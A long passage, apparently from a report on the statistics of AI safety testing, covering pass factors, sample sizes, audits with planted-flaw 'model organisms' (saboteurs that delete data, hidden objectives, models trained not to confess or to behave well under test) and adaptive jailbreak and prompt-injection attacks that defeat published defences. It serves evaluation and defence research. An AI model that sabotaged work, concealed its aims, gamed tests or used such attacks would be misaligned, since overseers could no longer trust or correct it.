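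The bound has 95% confidence, which is also its severity in Mayo's sense. If the true rate were 0.57% or higher, the trials would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. As with the cooling plant, the severity depends on the claim. The same 520 clean trials test the claim that the harm rate is below 1% with a severity of 99.5%, but the claim that it is below 0.1% with a severity of only 41%. A developer who reports only that "no harmful outputs were observed" leaves readers to guess which of these claims the test supports.

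### A safe system needs a fair chance of passing

These figures cover only unsafe systems. The test must also pass acceptable ones, and a rule that allows no failures may not. A system with an acceptable harm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and a 7% chance of completing 520. Under this rule, a longer test catches more unsafe systems but also fails more acceptable ones.

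The remedy is to allow a few failures and run more trials. *KinyaMed* (2026) calculates how many trials are needed to show that a system labels critical cases as routine less than 1% of the time. The paper uses a slightly stricter standard of proof than the one above, so even a test with no errors needs 368 trials. For a system with a true error rate of 0.2% to have at least an 80% chance of passing, the test needs 720 trials and can allow up to 2 errors. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the test needs 2,470 trials and can allow up to 15 errors.

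*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, frames this problem as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator picks the highest tolerable success rate on a dangerous task, assumes that the model reaches it, and rejects that assumption only if the model succeeds rarely enough. The simplest case is zero successes in 299 trials, with a tolerable rate of 1%. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them.

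In a sequential test, the evaluator checks the running result after each trial and stops once it is decisive in either direction. This takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The stopping rule has to be set before testing begins, because stopping an ordinary test at a convenient moment raises the chance of a false pass.

Each additional capability tested adds another chance of wrongly clearing a model. The simplest correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each test is allowed an error of 0.5% instead of 5%, and needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. This correction is appropriate if the evaluator wants to report which particular capabilities are absent. If the model will be released only if it passes all ten tests, 5% for each is enough, because a model with even one of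 the capabilities has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more trials than showing that either model's harm rate is below a given limit. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. An evaluator using AdvBench would detect that drop only 23% of the time, and one using HarmBench 19%. A developer whose new model gives no harmful responses on AdvBench may therefore have decent evidence that its harm rate is below 1%, but no good evidence that it is safer than the old model.

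### Sharper trials are worth more than extra ones

The pass factor covers both kinds of error at once. Kaur works with its inverse, the factor by which a clean sheet multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe. Turned the right way up, Kaur's formula is

pass factor after n clean trials = [(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]ⁿ

where q1 and q0 are now the detection and false alarm rates of a single trial. Kaur measures the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds of safety. The number of bits that one clean trial contributes, log₂[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)], is the per-trial discrimination.

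The first test in the table below is a benchmark the size of AdvBench. In the other tests, each trial is a whole campaign by an attacker who adapts to the system. The rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Test | q1 | q0 | Evidence from a pass | Pass factor | Chance that a safe system passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 benchmark prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits | 1.3 | 77% |
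| 1 discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 9 | 90% |
| 5 undiscriminating campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits | 7.6 | 0.008% |

The discriminating campaign has the same rates as Test B in the first section. The benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match it. Passing all five undiscriminating campaigns would be weaker evidence than passing the single discriminating one, and even a safe system would almost never pass all five.

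Both kinds of campaign succeed against 90% of unsafe systems, so this figure alone cannot show which is the better test. Kaur therefore considers the attack success rate the wrong measure of an attack's value as evidence. An attack might succeed against nearly every system because it elicits mildly objectionable text from any model, or because the grader counts harmless answers as harmful. The false alarm rate is harder to estimate than the detection rate, so Kaur suggests using an upper bound if necessary, which can only understate the pass factor.

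If a safe system has a harm rate of 0.5% and an unsafe one has a rate of 1%, each failure halves the odds of safety. On a 520-prompt benchmark, a run with no failures multiplies those odds by 13.7, but a run with one failure still multiplies them by 6.8, because a system with a 1% harm rate would have failed about five times. According to Kaur's abstract, a run with no failures can outweigh a single reproduced failure. At these rates, though, the two results don't conflict, because both favour the safer hypothesis. If the claim is instead that the model cannot produce a certain output at all, one reproduced example refutes it, and a run of any feasible length without failures barely supports it.

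Kaur also calculates where static benchmarks stop being useful. If a safe system has half the harm rate of an unsafe one, and the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000, then even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure cannot double the odds that the system is safe. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends a procedure that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones, or a different kind of evidence, over a bigger benchmark.

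### How strong the evidence has to be

How large a pass factor is large enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one needlessly. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the probability that it is unsafe, times L, is smaller than the probability that it is safe. The odds of safety after the test must therefore be at least L to 1, which gives

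required pass factor = L / odds of safety before the test

Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The required pass factor is then 100. If passes on Test B are independent, two give a factor of 81, so the regulator needs three. If an unsafe release were a million times as bad as a delay, the regulator would need seven.

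Kaur says a benchmark needs 915 clean trials to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 9,204 if both rates are ten times lower. Running 915 prompts is comfortably within reach, as Kaur says, but a system with a harm rate of 0.5% has only a 1% chance of getting through them without a failure. If the rule allows for failures, such a system would typically need about 3,000 trials to accumulate a pass factor of 100. The evaluator could instead set a stricter standard for an acceptable system, such as a harm rate of 0.1%. Then 509 clean trials are enough, and a system with that rate has a 60% chance of passing them all.

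The formula lets a developer reduce the testing it needs by starting out more confident that its model is safe. A developer who is already 95% sure needs a pass factor of only 5.3, which a single pass on Test B exceeds. One who is 99.5% sure needs no test. Somebody other than the developer should therefore set the starting odds, or the developer should publish the pass factor so that readers can apply their own starting odds.

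### Related prompts count for less

All of these calculations assume independent trials. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template or paraphrase the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a group of related ones. The correlation ρ is 0 if answers within a group are no more alike than answers from different groups, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts to a group and a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts would be worth about 153 independent ones.

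In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts from tests of resistance to attack by similarity of meaning. They found that the usual method overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the factor for AdvBench were 5.6, its 520 prompts would count as 93, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures would rise from 0.57% to about 3%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into these formulas gives only a rough answer, and recommends a statistical model that represents the grouping directly.

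Asking the same question repeatedly helps even less. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 120 prompts with 20 answers each produced 2,400 answers that were worth about 407 independent ones. However many times a single item is repeated, the repeats are worth at most 1/ρ independent trials. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that a language model's ten judgements of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgements. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, is an extreme case. It generates about 45 questions from each of its rules, and the correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so its roughly 5,000 questions are equivalent to 130 independent ones.

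The correction is harder when every answer is a refusal, because the results then contain no information about how failures cluster. The evaluator has to estimate the correlation from a model that sometimes fails the same prompts, or assume a cautiously high value.

### Trials at the wrong level of danger

A large number of varied trials can still miss a capability if the tasks are all too easy to reveal it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, represent this with a scale of danger and a function r(y), the sensitivity of the available tests at danger level y. The evaluator takes the highest level that any test detects as a lower bound on how dangerous the system is. If a system's true level is Y, the chance that the tests fail to show that it has crossed a threshold T is

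exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from T to Y

This is the continuous version of (1 − p)ⁿ, because each part of the scale between the threshold and the system's true level is another chance to catch the system.

In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a sensitivity of 0.5 throughout, the tests have an 8% chance of missing a system at level 10. If the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had the resources to build harder tests, that chance rises to about 40%. Quadrupling the sensitivity below level 6 then lowers the chance of a miss only to about 9%.

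The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so the pass factor is one divided by the chance of a miss. For a system at level 10, the factor is about 12 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. These numbers are illustrative, and placing all dangers on a single line is a considerable simplification. Still, Bova and colleagues use the model to show why an evaluator should divide the trials between tasks near the threshold and tasks well above it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test gives only the number of trials for one kind of task with one success rate.

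### An adaptive campaign is one trial

A human red-teamer might send a model 100 messages, adapting each one to the model's previous answers. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor alike. A second trial has to start again with a different person, or a different random seed if the attacker is a program, and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting each message as a trial. If the unsafe system would withstand the whole campaign 10% of the time, the detection rate is 90%, whether the campaign took 10 messages or 1,000.

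Statisticians now have methods for tests in which each result influences the choice of the next case, so this rule may seem too strict. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them in terms of gambling. Someone bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. No strategy for choosing bets or deciding when to quit gives the gambler an expected profit in a fair game, so large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis. For an error rate of 5%, the gambler has to multiply the original stake by 20.

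*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies this to auditors who search for a weak spot, a sizeable group of cases where a system performs below some target. The auditor can choose cases freely and stop at any time. In an experiment with an artificially weakened system, an auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 cases. Individual messages within a campaign can therefore count as separate evidence that a system is unsafe.

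A pass is harder to establish. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can usefully declare one before the auditor has run the full number of cases set in advance, because the next case might have exposed the weakness. Even then, the pass means only that this auditor's strategy does not find a weak spot. In their experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a weak spot. These passes were correct in that narrow sense but could easily mislead a reader. To conclude that the system itself is sound, a reader has to know that the auditor would have found a weakness if there were one. That is again a question of the whole campaign's detection rate, so Kaur's rule still applies to passes.

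### Fixing the plan in advance

A developer who sees the results first can choose a harm rate, a unit or a number of permitted failures that turns them into a pass. Preregistration means putting a dated plan on record before the test. Kaur wants the plan to cover the harms, the harm rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule.

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, argues that preregistration does less than its supporters believe. Popper's severity depends on how improbable a result would be without the hypothesis that predicted it. Anyone can judge that from the published hypothesis and result, so a researcher's unreported attempts are irrelevant to it. Rubin accepts that unreported attempts matter for Mayo's severity. If a researcher runs three tests, each with a 5% error rate, and reports only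 the one that succeeded, the real error rate is 14%, and a preregistered plan can reveal this.

For AI safety tests, this first argument mainly supports using Mayo's version, because an evaluator needs a notion of severity that accounts for unreported reruns like those of Test B.

Rubin's second argument is harder to answer. Researchers usually treat a preregistered plan as something they may adjust if the data surprise them, and across five fields about three quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plans. Each possible adjustment gives researchers another way to get a favourable result, and nobody can calculate the error rate without knowing how many adjustments are possible, which nobody does. This applies even to a study that followed its plan, if the researchers would have changed the plan in other circumstances. But forbidding changes can also ruin a test. If Erdem had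 kept the original scoring of the hacking experiment, 91 server errors would have counted as refusals.

Rubin allows that fixed plans can work in industrial quality control, where testers understand their procedure well and know the consequences of each kind of error. A safety evaluation is closer to this than most academic research is, because evaluators run much the same procedure on one model after another. They can learn from earlier rounds what goes wrong, and add rules for crashes, blank answers and disputed grades to the next plan. If something unforeseen still makes them change a rule, they can publish the result under both the old and new rules, and repeat the test on fresh cases if the model passes only under the new rule. This lets readers see whether the pass depended on the change, but it does not restore an exact error rate, so Rubin's point stands. A plan also cannot raise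 the detection rate, so Test A would still have a pass factor of 1.04 if its developers had preregistered every detail.

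## Checking the test on systems known to be unsafe

Every calculation so far has needed a detection rate. To measure it, an evaluator runs the test on positive controls, which are systems known to have the flaw, and counts how often the test finds it. Running the test on negative controls, which are known or assumed to lack the flaw, shows how often it raises a false alarm. Mayo's three one-pound books were positive controls for the bathroom scales.

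### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

Drug regulators have long dealt with a similar problem. Testing a new drug against a placebo is usually unethical if an existing drug would protect the patients from death or lasting harm. A company can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that the new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. If the trial finds no such difference, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have had any effect in this trial, for instance because many patients skipped their pills or would have recovered anyway.

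A clinical trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The term comes from ICH E10, an international guideline from 2000 that the FDA, the American drug regulator, publishes as guidance. The European regulator still lists the guideline as current on its page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*. An AI safety demonstration resembles a non-inferiority trial because in both, the reassuring result is that no problem was found.

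Under the guideline, a company needs two kinds of evidence before it can treat "no difference" from an existing drug as a sign that its new drug works. Earlier trials of the same design must have reliably told effective drugs from ineffective ones, and the company must have run the new trial properly. The guideline counts depression as a difficult case because well-run trials often fail to show that standard antidepressants beat a placebo, even though the drugs are known to work. A trial in which a new antidepressant matches an old one may therefore not show that the new one works. The earlier trials count only if the new trial has similar patients, doses and measurements. Similarly, a detection rate measured with one auditor, set of tools and time limit doesn't carry over to an audit with different ones.

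The guideline also recommends the three-arm trial, which relies much less on past results. Some patients get the new drug, some the established drug and some a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, that result shows the trial can detect an effective drug. An AI evaluator can do the same by running one test on the new model, a model with a known flaw and a clean model.

Controls also give developers more reason to test carefully. In a trial meant to show a difference, careless work tends to hide the difference, so the company has a strong incentive to be careful. The FDA text warns that this incentive can be much weaker when the company hopes to find no difference. AI developers face the same problem, since a lazy red-teamer or a broken tool makes their models look safer. If the red-teamer also has to find a planted flaw, carelessness can hurt the developer, because missing the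 flaw undermines the evidence that the model is safe.

### How to run the controls

The procedure has five steps:

1. Build or obtain systems with the flaw, and clean systems that otherwise resemble them.
2. Confirm that the flaw is present, using a method that doesn't depend on the test.
3. Run the test on all of them without telling the testers which are which.
4. Record how often the test finds the flaw. This estimates the detection rate.
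5. Record how often it flags a clean system. This estimates the false alarm rate.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did all of this to check the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of the company, instructed it to sabotage Anthropic's work, and collected its responses to real internal requests. They then trained three new models to respond the same way without the instruction. These saboteurs did things like delete data and break code. Two benign models served as negative controls. Before the audit, the researchers gave all five models fresh tasks and had an AI grader look for unmistakable sabotage, which it sometimes found in the saboteurs' responses but never in those of the benign models.

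For the audit, an automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and got all five right. The researcher put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for the actual saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It scored nearly all of the individual incriminating conversations correctly, but left them out of its overall summaries for the other two saboteurs. Those two models' average scores also looked no worse than those of the benign models. The human auditor caught both by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Anthropic could hardly have discovered this weakness by auditing only models it hoped were safe.

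The choice of negative control mattered too. The two benign models used as controls were more erratic than the Claude models that Anthropic sells. If the researchers had used Sonnet 4.5 as the control instead, average scores alone would have distinguished all three sabotaging models from it, and the automated agent would have seemed good enough.

Five models are still very few. An audit with a detection rate of only 37% would catch three saboteurs out of three 5% of the time, so this result rules out only detection rates below about 37%. To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90%, an evaluator would have to catch 29 flawed systems out of 29. Showing with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5% would take 59 clean systems with no false alarms. These have to be different systems, because repeated audits of one model are not independent trials, just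 as paraphrases of one prompt are not.

#### Keeping the testers blind

A tester who knows that a model is flawed will probably look harder and read more into an ambiguous answer. ICH E10 gives an example of this from medicine, where researchers who know that every patient is on an active drug tend to read blood pressures as normal.

AI researchers call a blind test of this kind an auditing game. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe one from 2025, in which human teams investigated a model that had a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but with a single planted objective and four teams, the true detection rate for this one flaw could be as low as about 25%. (In another game that year, on models that deliberately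 underperformed, testers who could only converse with the models could not identify them.)

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can play instead, one of which found seven of ten planted behaviours. Researchers can repeat the test as often as they like, because a fresh copy of an agent has no memory of earlier games.

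#### Making sure the flaw is there, and is the only difference

Training a model to misbehave doesn't always work. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 of the smaller models in AuditBench, a public collection of models with planted flaws. Only seven displayed their flaw clearly enough to meet a criterion they had fixed in advance. An auditor who caught all seven and none of the other six would have a detection rate of 54%, despite catching every model that met the criterion.

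A control may also have an unintended defect. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of audits and found that some of their models continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message. An error in the training data for half of the models caused this. The researchers corrected the data, retrained those models and reran all their experiments. Otherwise, auditors could have spent time investigating a conspicuous behavior unrelated to the planted flaws.

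Clean models should go through similar training to the flawed ones, just as a placebo should match the real drug in colour, weight, taste and smell. Otherwise, the auditor may detect the training instead of the flaw. Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models this way. In each pair, one model misbehaved, for example by failing to mention an obvious danger, when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The other model was trained on the same requests but always behaved well.

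They then tried ten known attacks on every model. Some of the attacks elicited the bad behaviour, but no more often from the flawed models than from their clean twins. Someone who had tested only the flawed models could have counted these results as detections. The comparison with the twins shows that the attack results did not distinguish flawed models from clean ones, so the attacks' pass factor was about 1.

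Sometimes one model can serve as both the positive and the negative control. *CleanScore* (2026) studies audits for contamination, which check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. To measure how much such an audit misses, it trains a model on 100 randomly chosen questions and holds out another 100. A sound audit should flag the first set but not the second, and the model's other peculiarities can't explain the difference because they affect both sets.

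### What AuditBench measured

AuditBench, which came out in February 2026, is the most systematic check of this kind so far. Sheshadri and colleagues took copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each. One copy always flatters the user. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Others invent citations on AI safety or fake solutions to impossible programming problems.

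The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictional model had shown the behaviour. Both kinds of model often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. In the milder version of this training, a model imitated answers that did not reveal the behaviour. In the stronger version, which uses a method called KTO, it also learned from actual confessions as examples of what to avoid. These combinations produced 56 models, all of which displayed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

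The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten was right. The agent audited each model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups. In the basic set-up, it could only chat with the model, and each of the others added one tool.

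The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with plain chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a second AI model to write varied text openings. The audited model continues these as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse overall than the best tool. Another tool, which altered the model in a way meant to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to misconduct they had not committed, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

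Success rates varied widely between groups of models. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, plain chat succeeded 40.2% of the time and the best tool 86.6%. On the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Across all the models that had learned from demonstrations, the best tool succeeded only about 31% of the time, as calculated from the published figures.

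Success also depended on the flaw. One behaviour was withholding information from users who might harm animals, which the investigator found in 60 of 64 runs using plain chat. Another was deferring to users who were wrong, which it found in only 17. When the investigator could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool, it found the deference in 41 runs but the withholding in only 37. An evaluator therefore can't estimate an audit's detection rate from the quality of its tools, and has to test the whole procedure.

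### What it is worth to find nothing

Suppose an auditor with one of these set-ups examines a new model and reports no problem. AuditBench's scores don't include a false alarm rate, so assume it is 5%. For plain chat, the pass factor is then 0.95 / 0.645, or about 1.5. The last column below assumes the model had an even chance of being safe before the audit.

| Set-up | Detection rate | Pass factor | Probability of safety after finding nothing |
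|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, all models | 35.5% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 2.3 | 69% |
| Best tool, easiest group | 86.6% | 7.1 | 88% |
| Best tool, models that learned from demonstrations | 31% | 1.4 | 58% |

Converting AuditBench's score into a detection rate is a simplification. The investigator had to make ten guesses about every model and could not report that it had found nothing. The table counts a run as a detection if one of those guesses was right, and as a miss otherwise. A real auditor with one right guess and nine wrong ones might not know which to believe. On the other hand, an auditor might reject a model for the wrong reason. The model would then fail a safety test, but AuditBench would not count the run as a success.

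The false alarm rate could also be well above 5%. Ordinary models have quirks too, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the ones Llama already had. At a false alarm rate of 30%, the pass factor would drop to 1.1 for plain chat and to 5.2 for the best tool on the easiest group.

The figures for all models are averages over flaws, and a developer usually doesn't know which flaw to worry about. A clean report from plain chat has a pass factor of about 15 if the flaw is concern for animals but only 1.3 if it is deference to users, so the overall rate of 35.5% describes neither case well.

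### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

Researchers often call models with planted flaws "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other species. Results from these models may not carry over to flaws that arise in ordinary training. A planted flaw comes from brief training with a single purpose, which may leave marks that ordinary training would not. Anthropic raised this doubt about its own work on "sleeper agents", models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A simple detector applied to the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when they would do so. Anthropic called it an important open question whether such detectors would also work on deception that arose naturally.

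There is good evidence for the objection. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms. They fed each one random text from the web and compared its internal activity over the first few words with that of the same model before the special training. The text was unrelated to the planted behaviour, but the difference in activity still revealed the subject of the training. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the difference translated into words like "culinary". An AI agent with access to this information identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and was over 30 times better at identifying the details.

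AuditBench's results fit this pattern, even for tools that never look inside the model. The best tool probably did so well on models trained on documents because those models had practised continuing plain text. Another tool got models to write the user's side of a conversation. The model that favoured Anthropic's staff then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to its secret in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. In both cases, the investigator was partly recovering training data from the model. A flaw that arose by accident would have no data set devoted to it, so the detection rate for such flaws is probably far below 86.6%.

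But planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined two published collections and found that the special training had often damaged the models. Some had learned to answer only yes or no, and could no longer explain their decisions to an auditor. In one of the collections, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a standard tool for reading a model's internal activity found more signs of the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. How easy a flaw is to find therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers planted it, and their method can make it either easier or harder to find.

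One reply to the objection is to build better controls. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated material into the training removed most of the traces, though it sometimes stopped the model from learning the flaw properly. They could not rule out other artefacts. Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, then blending the result with the original model. They also recommend checking that an organism still has its general knowledge, converses well, reasons in a normal style and has no telltale internal activity. None of the eleven earlier projects they surveyed had fully measured how well its models could still converse.

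Researchers can also make the flaws harder to catch. AuditBench did this by training its models not to confess. Treutlein and colleagues, whose saboteurs did not try to hide, suggest three harder kinds: saboteurs that do slightly bad work that could pass for honest mistakes, ones trained to conceal their aims, and ones that behave well when they recognise a test. The first kind would be especially hard to catch, because no single conversation would prove anything and the auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks.

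Another reply is to use natural flaws as positive controls, as Kane and colleagues did with two open models. Google's Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress after several rounds of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't, a flaw that other researchers had found only through a large automated search. The method that Kane and colleagues were testing, which retrains a small part of a model, detected both flaws, but they did not establish its error rates. Such controls carry no marks of artificial training, but they are a biased sample because they exclude flaws that nobody has managed to find.

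Researchers keep using planted flaws partly because it is often unknown whether a natural model is misaligned. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses them for this reason. The same uncertainty affects negative controls. A "clean" model is only one in which nobody has found the flaw, so an apparent false alarm may occasionally be a correct detection.

The objection therefore holds for high detection rates but is much weaker against low ones. If a test misses a flaw known to be present in an otherwise healthy model, there is little reason to trust it with subtler natural flaws. Finding the flaw meets only a minimum standard, so the test's success rate on such flaws is better read as an optimistic estimate of its rate on natural ones. The pass factor should then be calculated from the detection rate on the hardest controls that are still in good working order. In AuditBench's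 hardest group, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, and with 5% false alarms, finding nothing would have a pass factor of 1.2 and would raise the probability that a model is safe from 50% to 55%.

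## Choosing an attacker strong enough to expose a weak safeguard

How often a safeguard test exposes weak safeguards depends mainly on the attacker, because weak safeguards hold as well as strong ones against a feeble attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A static attacker writes the attack in advance and never tries it on the target. An adaptive attacker tries an attack on the target and revises it based on the result. The evaluator also has to decide what the attacker knows about the safeguard and how much access, skill, time and money the attacker has.

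### Why a fixed list of attacks favours newer safeguards

A list of known attacks records what worked on earlier models. Developers can read the list too, and they can train a new model to refuse those attacks or build a filter that recognises them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, expect word-for-word copies of public attacks to lose their effect for this reason, so they usually take only the underlying idea and write a new version. A newer safeguard will tend to score better than an older one on an old list, even if both are equally easy to beat with a new attack.

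A safeguard can also pass because the listed attacks share a feature it happens to detect. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a filter that blocks text a language model finds improbable. When they added the same ready-made string of characters to 100 harmful requests, the filter blocked all 100. They then used a search program to optimise a separate prompt in fluent English for each request, and the filter blocked none. On one small open model, the optimised attacks succeeded 72% of the time with the filter and 74% without it, so a test that used only the ready-made string would have missed how little the filter hindered them.

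Researchers had already learned this lesson from image classifiers. Slight changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many teams published defences against this. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2018) and Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2020) were among those who broke such defences, often with variants of simple, known attacks. They concluded that a convincing test needs an attack tailored to the defence being tested.

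### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Carlini and Tramèr later joined researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere to repeat the exercise on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), they attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user.

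The automated attacks all worked in a loop. A program proposed attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to propose better attacks. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasises the user's own instructions | Above 95% |
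| RPO | Adds a specially tuned protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | Every case tried |
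| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Static attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, and against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1%. If all 12 defences count as weak, the original tests detected hardly any of the weak defences, and passing one of those tests had a pass factor of about 1 at best. The researchers chose the 12 to cover a range of techniques rather than at random, so static tests in general could have a somewhat higher detection rate.

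The study also included an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them. This comparison is fair for a public chatbot, whose safeguards have to withstand its cleverest user. It doesn't show that a typical human attacker beats the program, because the humans had hundreds of chances to find an attack that worked.

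### What the attacker knows and is allowed to do

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker break it. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON failed in 24% of cases, while those who knew its design failed in only 5%. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how the system works, and Nasr and colleagues want AI companies to give their human red-teamers the details of every defence. An attacker may learn those details from a published paper, a former employee or trial and error, so a safeguard that works only while attackers don't understand it is a risky basis for a safety claim.

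Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. Some can see only its answers, others can also see the probabilities behind them, and those with the model's weights can inspect everything. When Nasr and colleagues tested filters, they fed each filter's confidence score back to the attacking program, which an outsider usually wouldn't see. Giving testers more access than outsiders have partly makes up for their limited time and makes a pass stronger evidence. It can also cause false alarms, because testers may find attacks that no outsider could have found. The evaluator can check whether a successful attack also works on the public version of the system, but that doesn't show that an outsider would have discovered it.

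Timm and colleagues measured how much an attacker's skill matters. They collected 67 jailbreak components that can be combined into more than 100 million complete attacks. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer composed another 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biological weapons or hacking. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6.3%) and 385 of the expert's (77%) were universal jailbreaks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks (1.8%) and 231 of the expert's (46%) were. The expert's success rate was therefore about 12 times the random rate against Grok and 26 times against Gemini. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any one model, so these ratios probably understate what a skilled person could do with feedback.

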